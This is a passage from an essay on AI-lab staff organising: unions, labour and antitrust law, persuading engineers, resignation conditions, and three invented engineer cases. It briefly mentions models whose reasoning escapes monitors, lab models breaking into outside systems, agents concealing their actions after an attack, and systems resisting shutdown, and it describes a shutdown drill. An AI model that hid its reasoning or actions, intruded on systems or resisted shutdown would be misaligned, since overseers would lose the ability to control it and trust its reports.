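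Employees also claim credit for changes in OpenAI's politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI had resisted regulation, but it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and then, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

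OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence it, so staff may have pushed for changes that executives were already inclined to make. None of these concessions delayed a model. OpenAI gave up some political freedom, which it may value less than a month of training.

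### The proposal for a union

In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten proposed a union, or a group much like one, which would be more permanent than a letter. The group would not need official recognition, which usually requires a majority in a secret ballot. Two employees acting together over their working conditions already have some legal protection, so a few researchers could start the group, and could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

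The existing group closest to this is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced two days after Coxon's thread. According to The Irish Times, the coalition wants stronger safeguards and helps workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to leave should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed. The coalition isn't a union, but Scott Alexander says it is looking into other ways to organise.

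He suggests that such a group could set a deadline for the company to let in the independent evaluators it promised in September, and could demand to know how much computing power goes to safety. It could also make the company slower to fire people on weak evidence, as he believes OpenAI did in October with the three safety researchers. OpenAI maintains that the researchers mishandled sensitive information.

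His best argument is aimed at staff who already trust their managers. Executives find it hard to make believable promises, because nobody inside the company can enforce them. OpenAI, for example, promised computing power to its Superalignment team and broke that promise. A staff group that received the chip figures every quarter could have reported the shortfall within months.

American technology workers have little experience with collective action. According to Andrias, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, and the usual explanations include high pay and identifying with the company's mission. But conditions are getting worse. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes full-time engineers who now face mass layoffs and algorithmic surveillance, as contractors and warehouse staff do.

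Ordinary grievances like these may motivate more people to sign than the fear of extinction does. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data from their computers to train AI. Only 62 people at Meta had signed Pacing the Frontier when it appeared. Similarly, Alexander would start with the automation of AI research because it frightens people who worry about losing control of AI and threatens the jobs of colleagues who don't.

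### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In the leading case, a Baltimore company fired seven machinists who had walked out of its machine shop in 1959 because the furnace had broken and the shop was cold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the firings were illegal. So Alexander is right that an informal group has rights.

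Whether a safety demand counts depends on whom it would protect. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, considered two nurses who had reported dangerous heat in a nursing home to the state. It held that they had no protection, because they had complained on behalf of the patients. Had they complained that the heat made their own work unbearable, they would probably have won. By that reasoning, some demands are much safer than others:

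| Demand | Link to the employees' own jobs | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment for reporting dangers | Direct | Strong |
| Limits on automating researchers' work | Direct | Strong |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Direct, if the complaint is about workload | Fairly strong |
| Outside audits of new models | Indirect | Doubtful |
| A pause in training | Mostly concerns the public | Weak |

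Protection here means the company may not punish people for making the demand, but it doesn't have to agree to it. Alexander considers the argument that an AI catastrophe would also ruin working conditions at AI companies, but admits the argument would probably fail in court.

The Act doesn't cover supervisors or managers, a serious problem that his proposal leaves out. A supervisor can be anyone who uses independent judgement to assign or direct other people's work. In 1980 the Supreme Court also excluded professors at Yeshiva University as managers, because in practice they decided the university's academic policy. A lab's lawyers could say the same of senior researchers who choose what goes into the next training run, so the Act may not protect the employees with the most leverage.

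The Act protects a full walkout over working conditions, but the Board generally treats refusing one task while drawing pay for the rest as an unprotected partial strike. Engineers can therefore be fired for jointly refusing to build one dangerous feature while carrying on with their other work. During an ordinary strike over pay or conditions, employers may hire permanent replacements. The replaced strikers remain employees and have a right to return when a suitable job opens, so Alexander's summary that companies can fire them is not strictly correct.

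He expects none of this to matter much, because firing dozens of top researchers would be ruinous and would make national news. He is probably right about researchers who are hard to replace. But other companies have fired staff they could spare. Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. For an engineer with common skills, the law is probably most of the protection available. A fired employee has six months to file a charge, a contested case can take years, and the usual remedy is the old job and back pay.

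### Acting across companies

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they build, and fear of it is one reason the labs have hesitated to arrange a slowdown. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that their employees could arrange one instead. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a looped transformer, a network that runs its data through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of its reasoning happens where monitors can't read it. The managers say Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried. If it would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear being overtaken by the other. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build one, but he hopes such a deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

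Antitrust law gives him some support. The Clayton Act of 1914 exempts unions, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that the exemption lasts as long as a union pursues its own interests and doesn't combine with non-labor groups. Four years later it ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out competitors' equipment. Two staff groups that agree between themselves about working conditions are therefore fairly safe legally, but not if executives have quietly encouraged the deal. Yet Alexander recommends the plan particularly to employees who like their managers and want to give those managers more options.

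He acknowledges that his example may be borderline, and that a court would ask whether it was really a tacit deal between Altman and Amodei. He would welcome borderline cases anyway, because the publicity would help, the penalties would probably be weak, and the race might end before the lawsuit does. But an engineer who loses their job over a borderline strike would also have to wait a long time for a court to rule.

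The telephone call could also cause legal trouble, because OpenAI's staff can't ask whether Anthropic's staff would strike over a looped transformer without revealing that OpenAI is considering one. Labour law lets employees discuss their pay and conditions with outsiders, but it doesn't let them share trade secrets with a competitor's engineers. The two groups would do better to agree in advance on a general rule, such as refusing to work on any model whose reasoning can't be monitored, so that nobody has to mention a current project.

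Strikes meant to put pressure on another company are riskier. In 1982 the Supreme Court decided that American dockworkers had broken the law by refusing to unload Soviet goods after the invasion of Afghanistan, because the refusal hurt importers who had no part in the dispute. Engineers who strike against their own lab over its plans avoid this problem, but a union at a cloud company that refused to run a lab's training jobs might face it. In another dockworkers' case that year, the Court held that federal courts generally can't order strikers back to work even when their strike is political, although the employer can still pursue other remedies.

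British law is stricter. It protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about the workers' own jobs and conditions, requires a ballot first, and gives no protection to sympathy strikes. DeepMind's London staff would find it very hard to join a stoppage over a model being built in California.

### Whose union it would be

Members decide a union's demands, and most employees of a frontier lab are not safety campaigners. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 researchers were worried about catastrophe, and they would lose any vote that split the staff over that risk. Anthropic's employees also hold shares that may lose value if the company slows down. A union could also oppose good safety measures. Meta's workers organised against the monitoring of their computers, but a lab needs some of that monitoring to stop its own staff from stealing a model. A small voluntary group like the coalition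 avoids these problems because only worried people join, but it can't claim to speak for everyone.

Staff power also makes the companies less predictable to governments. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies support a proposal one moment and oppose it the next, and a source close to the administration said that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates. A White House official disagreed and praised OpenAI as a partner. If any agreement on slowing down must also satisfy a few hundred researchers, a weak agreement may be harder to sign, but a good one could be too.

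Lovely points out that the threat to strike will also weaken as AI agents take over the research. If OpenAI's agents could have carried on alone in August, a walkout by every researcher would have removed only about a quarter of the company's research labour. But the agents still needed too much human help to work alone, so a strike in 2026 would have stopped much more of the work.

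## How to discuss the choice with an engineer

There is some evidence on which arguments machine-learning researchers find convincing, but most of it comes from academics rather than lab staff, and the most detailed studies are from 2022.

### Which arguments reach researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had papers at two leading conferences. Gates presented them with the argument that people may fail to give a very capable system the goals they intend. Gates also presented the argument, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence, that such a system would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. The researchers split roughly evenly on both. Those who disagreed often said that testing or human oversight would catch the problem, or that designers would choose a better objective.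 Of the 55 who answered a question about doing alignment research themselves, 13 showed some interest, and almost all of those 13 first wanted to learn more or have a specific research question.

Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, but Gates had no comparison group, participants were describing their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, and the new action could be small.

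Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers for their own field. They rated Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how larger models unexpectedly gain new abilities highest, and Joseph Carlsmith's philosophical case that power-seeking AI could end in catastrophe lowest. The exact ranking means little with only 28 people, and liking an article doesn't mean being persuaded by it.

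Many engineers will accept part of the argument before the conversation starts. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though only about 15% of those invited took part. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, so a sceptical engineer may never have heard the argument that the persuader assumes they have rejected. The survey doesn't prove that learning the ideas makes people worry, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about them.

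Long debates between committed opponents change their views very little. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement was about how fast change would come. Events can settle that kind of disagreement, and an engineer who thought in 2023 that AI agents were decades away has since had reason to reconsider.

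Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held nearly 300 calls with experienced machine-learning professionals. In follow-up surveys, 79% of respondents said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. These people had chosen to take the call, though, and some would have got involved anyway. No one appears to have run an experiment that presented frontier-lab staff with different arguments and counted who later changed jobs.

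### What changed the minds of people who left

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published "What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?", a feature based on interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the feature, notes that they left in different years and for different reasons, including military work. In its reading, they already knew about the dangers when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

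At first, Jacob Coxon's work felt to him like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the strategy to others. Then he looked at what the company expected its next models to do, and it frightened him. He made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the coming year. He recalls that some of those involved no longer expected regulation in time, let alone an international agreement. He had assumed that all of society would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close.

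Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, partly on the Superalignment team, before moving to Anthropic, which he also later left. He thought both companies ended up building stronger models, which OpenAI justified by the benefits of AI and Anthropic by the irresponsibility of its rivals. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo kept hearing that the company should first gather power and then use it for good, which he calls moral debt. When he pushed for change there, managers listened carefully and agreed with him but did nothing.

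None of these changes of mind began with an outsider's argument about extinction. An engineer who already believes in the danger may therefore get more from being asked what the company's plan for next year relies on governments to do, and what the company will do if they don't. The engineer can put that question to a manager. However, the interviews are weak evidence about anyone else, because the magazine chose people who had left, which excludes anyone who heard the same plan, found it reassuring and stayed.

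### From the first question to the next meeting

**The persuader should know what the engineer believes and does.** Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises off-the-record interviews that the writer Jasmine Sun held with frontier-lab researchers. Some were hopeful for humanity, some thought the technology inevitable, some feared ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believed they were building humanity's worthy successor. A warning about extinction means something different to each of them. The persuader also needs to know what the engineer did last week, not only their job title.

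Listening may also make people more open to persuasion. In three field experiments that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, canvassers talked to almost 7,000 American voters about immigrants or transgender people. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter, attitudes shifted slightly, and the change lasted for months. These experiments dealt with prejudice rather than careers, so they are only weak evidence about conversations with engineers.

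NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives three reasons why people who accept the risk keep building AI: the benefits may be worth it, nobody can make a dangerous technology safe without building it, and someone worse may get there first. Each reason leads to a different conversation, so it helps to find out which one the engineer holds.

It helps to ask the engineer how large a risk from AI they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years, calls this number his "Faust parameter" and has written that it might be as high as 2%. If an engineer would accept 2% and thinks the risk is 1%, the disagreement is about the estimate. If they would accept 20% and think the risk is 10%, the disagreement is about who has the right to take such a risk for everyone else.

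The second reason often depends on whether safety is an engineering problem or a scientific one. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic in the city where a researcher called it an engineering problem and a protester strongly disagreed. David Robinson took the protester's side when he left OpenAI. He thinks the labs don't know how to align these systems and that more effort won't be enough. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of releasing models and learning from the results, because he thinks it gave companies a licence to be sloppy. According to Zvi, an OpenAI employee known as roon replied that this approach was how everyone had found out about the dangers. An engineer who agrees with roon might still be able to name a lesson from the past year that should have stopped the next release.

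The third reason is the one Coxon gave for Anthropic's racing. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compares racing to taking up the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings* because a rival is already carrying it. It helps to ask how far ahead the company is and what it would do with its lead.

The persuader should give the strongest case both for leaving and for turning to safety work. They should describe the case they reject well enough that an engineer who holds it would agree with the description.

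The best argument for leaving is that the engineer is putting people in danger without their consent, and that every excuse for staying depends on the company doing good later. An engineer can stop contributing to the harm without having a complete plan for the world.

The case for moving to safety work is that an engineer who has built these systems knows where they fail and can soon start fixing those failures without losing access to the systems.

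There is also a serious argument for staying in a capabilities job. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that many researchers think an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it. If somebody is going to build one regardless, a careful person might have a duty to try to build it first. On that view, an engineer who resigns leaves the decision to people who worry less.

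**The conversation should cover money and family**, including how many months the household could live on its savings, whose visa or health insurance depends on the job, and what the engineer's partner thinks. The partner should preferably be present for part of it. Leaving can also mean losing status and a sense of power. Kokotajlo remembers a researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that being at a lab had helped him cope with feeling powerless.

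Undecided people may be too inclined to stay put. The economist Steven Levitt got more than 20,000 people with a hard decision to toss a virtual coin. On big questions such as whether to quit a job, those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one and, on average, were happier six months later. The result may not carry over to engineers at AI labs, because his volunteers were torn enough to consult a coin and few of them can have been giving up a fortune in shares.

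**The persuader and the engineer should agree on a next step and a date.** The step could be a call with someone who has made the move, an hour with a lawyer, or a request to the engineer's manager. Setting a date helps a little. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues invited employees of a large company to get a flu vaccination, 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder got one, compared with 37% of those prompted to write down a day and a time. The two should also set a day to meet again, and the persuader should not raise the matter until then.

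### Conditions for leaving, written in advance

An engineer who keeps a list of reasons to resign, as a guard against value drift, has to word each condition carefully.

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause if it couldn't show its models were safe enough, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. An engineer who had written in 2025 "I will leave if we give up the commitment to pause" would have had to resign that month or explain to a friend why they hadn't.

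That example appears on a list that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote to question what kind of company Anthropic is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi presents it alongside the list Dario Amodei gave in reply. Calvin also mentions deals for $500 billion of computing and a draft bill that would override state laws. Amodei's list includes delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a costly clash with the Pentagon. Both lists are mostly accurate, so an engineer who waits to see whether the company is "still good on the whole" will always find support for either answer, which is why a condition has to name one event.

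The condition also has to leave little room for interpretation. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back. An engineer whose condition was "if our models turn out to be dangerous" could have spent months arguing about which description was right. A condition such as "if one of our models breaks into a real company's systems and we resume the same training within a month" would have been much harder to argue with.

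A list might look like this:

> I will give notice within two weeks if, before 30 June 2027:
>
> - the company launches a model that failed one of the company's safety tests;
> - it starts a large training run that AI agents designed and no person checked; or
> - I have made four written safety requests and none has changed a plan.
>
> If none of this happens, I will stay until that date and write a new list.

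The second condition is no longer far-fetched. The Standard reports that Coxon has accused Anthropic of planning to let its models build their successors as early as 2027. The third condition depends on the engineer's own record, so nobody at the company can keep it secret.

Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind shows what such a condition might have looked like for military work. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) recounts that he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent managers a 25-page alternative to Google's deal with the Pentagon. Google signed without what he considered binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he resigned. Nothing suggests that he had decided beforehand to leave if this happened, but someone in his position could have written that condition in one sentence.

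Conditions can also be wrong. For example, an engineer may learn that a failed test was faulty. The person holding the list should then have to agree to the change, because the engineer has a financial reason to believe it is justified. People who leave should also write a list of what would bring them back.

### Private talks, shaming and protests

Colleagues and former colleagues have an advantage because they can discuss the engineer's actual work. They also tend to write and talk in the technical style that the researchers in Gates's second study preferred. But even they may misjudge who is open to persuasion. Coxon didn't strike his friends as especially likely to leave for ethical reasons. He told Hindustan Times that he decided on his own before asking friends and people in AI safety for advice.

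Critics still called his exit part of a coordinated plot for regulation that would suit the biggest companies. A persuader who works for a campaign or a safety organisation should say so at the start, because an engineer who finds out later will wonder what else the persuader left out. One critic of the old forum plan to hold one-to-one talks with many researchers warned that they might find an organised effort to convert them weird or even objectionable, a concern that doesn't apply to a conversation between friends.

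Public appeals can still be well made. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon asking lab researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", and whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run without understanding the system's mind. He asked about their own future work and didn't accuse anybody of bad motives.

Shaming people gives them a reason to avoid whoever is doing it. An essay on ZNetwork describes protesters outside the New York office of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police, chanting at staff to quit. One young employee glanced back from the lobby, grimacing. The writer doubts the demand itself, because "everyone doing something I think is bad should quit" is useless for deciding who should. The better argument for shaming concerns its long-run effect. If working at a frontier lab came to seem disreputable, fewer graduates would apply,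 even if nobody already there was persuaded to leave.

Shame did change Coxon's behaviour. Within days of being ridiculed for keeping his OpenAI shares, he promised to give their value away. But he had already left, and he needed the public's respect. Engineers who saw this may have concluded that speaking out brings more abuse than keeping quiet.

Protests at lab offices have mostly won attention. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if other companies did. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week, and Reichstadter stopped after about a month. The press covered both strikes, but neither company made a commitment in response. In January 2026,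 Hassabis told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if everyone else joined. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it wasn't a promise, and nothing shows that the strike influenced him.

Protesters who marched in March 2026 asked the companies for the same conditional commitment and didn't get it either. Marketplace reports that Elliot Callender, the protester at the picnic, demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and is now planning actions at the US Capitol. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, protesters at its headquarters called for a ban on models that build their own successors. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of that day.

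Protests near offices can also frighten the people they are meant to reach. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group had disavowed him and any violence. An engineer who has been through a lockdown will probably be less willing to talk to protesters afterwards.

A couple of dozen people came to the picnic between the two offices. It won no concessions, but people who disagreed about almost everything spent an afternoon together. A picnic seems better than a protest for changing one engineer's mind, though protests are probably more useful for reaching politicians and the public.

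### Urging a sacrifice on someone else

In August 1914 a retired British admiral organised women to hand white feathers, a sign of cowardice, to men who weren't in uniform. Some of the men enlisted. But women also gave feathers to soldiers on leave and to men doing essential war work, and the government had to issue badges to protect its own workers. The women were asking men to risk their lives when they weren't risking their own, and they often knew nothing about the men they approached.

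Someone who urges an engineer to quit is in a milder version of this position. An ordinary engineer whose shares vest at $70,000 a month gives up $840,000 in a year to slow one lab by about three hours, or $280,000 an hour. The persuader pays nothing and may gain a recruit or a news story.

This doesn't make the advice wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that a criticism can be true even when the critic is in no position to make it. A doctor who smokes can still tell a patient to stop. The engineer also imposes a risk on people who get none of the pay, including the persuader, so asking the engineer to stop isn't only a request for charity.

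The persuader should tell the engineer honestly how little one departure may achieve, and should also offer practical help. A persuader with money can pay for a lawyer or lend six months' rent. One without money can make introductions to employers, help with applications and still take the engineer's calls a year later. Nobody should press an exhausted or depressed engineer to decide that week, and the persuader should be able to accept a refusal and remain a friend.

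The hunger strikers risked their own health, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to them. But a hunger strike also makes the engineer feel responsible for a stranger's health, which is a reason to give in that has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

### Three engineers

Hana, Viktor and Denise are invented. They work at similar labs, and the same person is trying to advise all three.

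**Hana** is 25 and builds file-sharing features for a coding assistant. She has been in the job for eight months, fears a catastrophe and wants to resign on Friday. She has student debt, no children and two months of savings.

Hana's work hardly changes the model, and many capable people would like her job. Even a research engineer who was as easy to replace would slow the lab by less than an hour a year by leaving. If Hana resigns on Friday, she is likely to spend her savings looking for work and then take whatever job she can get. She would do better to stay for now, ask to work on detecting misuse, and apply for safety jobs in the evenings. Being young makes the move easier. Matthew Khoriaty turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, which would have been far harder with a mortgage and two children. Hana and her adviser agree that she will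 send three applications by the end of January and that they will meet again on 1 February.

An offer from a good safety organisation would reverse the answer, and she should leave as soon as she has signed it. A transfer she couldn't refuse, to a team that automates AI research, would also reverse it. If she tried safety work for six months and found that she disliked it and wasn't good at it, an ordinary software job elsewhere would be a reasonable choice.

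**Viktor** is 43 and decides which ideas go into his lab's next pretraining run. He is about as productive as twenty ordinary researchers, and nobody comparable is available. He puts the chance of disaster at 15%. His vested shares would support his family for life, but his husband doesn't want to move and his daughters are at school nearby.

By the same rough method, his absence would slow the lab by about 84 hours a year. To do more good by staying, he would need at least a 12% chance each year of causing a month's slowdown that wouldn't happen otherwise. Few engineers have that much influence, but he might. Staying another three months would give up about 21 hours of delay, so one serious attempt is worth making if it has more than a 3% chance of causing that month's slowdown. He should ask the chief executive for a specific change to the next run, together with any senior colleagues who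 will join him, and set a deadline. If the company refuses, he should leave and say why. His family doesn't have to move, since he can afford to work from home on a small salary or none.

If his lab were instead six months ahead of a careless rival and had already set aside staff and chips to use that lead for safety work, leaving could do real harm, and he should probably stay. If managers had already agreed to two such requests and carried out neither, he should skip the attempt and resign now. If his real plan was to start his own lab, his adviser should try to talk him out of leaving.

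**Denise** is 36 and keeps training jobs running across tens of thousands of chips. She thinks the talk of extinction is marketing and puts the risk at one in a thousand. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) similarly calls it a story that the industry itself has imposed.

Her adviser puts it at 20%, so the same delay is worth 200 times as much to him as to her. If he asked her to resign, he would be asking her to give up her job because of his beliefs. He could instead ask about something she already cares about. The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but argues that they can still do enormous damage. One of Robinson's former colleagues at OpenAI praised his resignation essay, which compared AI labs with airports and nuclear plants, as substantive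 and free of ideology. Denise, who has spent her career preventing outages, might well agree with the essay.

They agree that on Thursday 14 January her team will run a drill: start a harmless test job full of agents, give the order to stop, and time how long it takes to confirm that nothing is still running. Before they next meet, on 1 February, she will write down how likely she thinks agents are to hide their actions from staff without being told to. Then she will read the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which, according to NDTV, found that many of the agents tried to conceal what they had done.

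If she wrote 1%, she has a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on her adviser. If she wrote 60% and still isn't worried about extinction, her doubts rest on something else, and her adviser can ask about that next. If the drill fails and managers refuse to fix the problem before the next large run, she would have good reason to refuse the work or leave, even if her estimate is one in a thousand. If the drill goes well and her estimate doesn't change, she should stay, and her adviser should stop asking her to quit.
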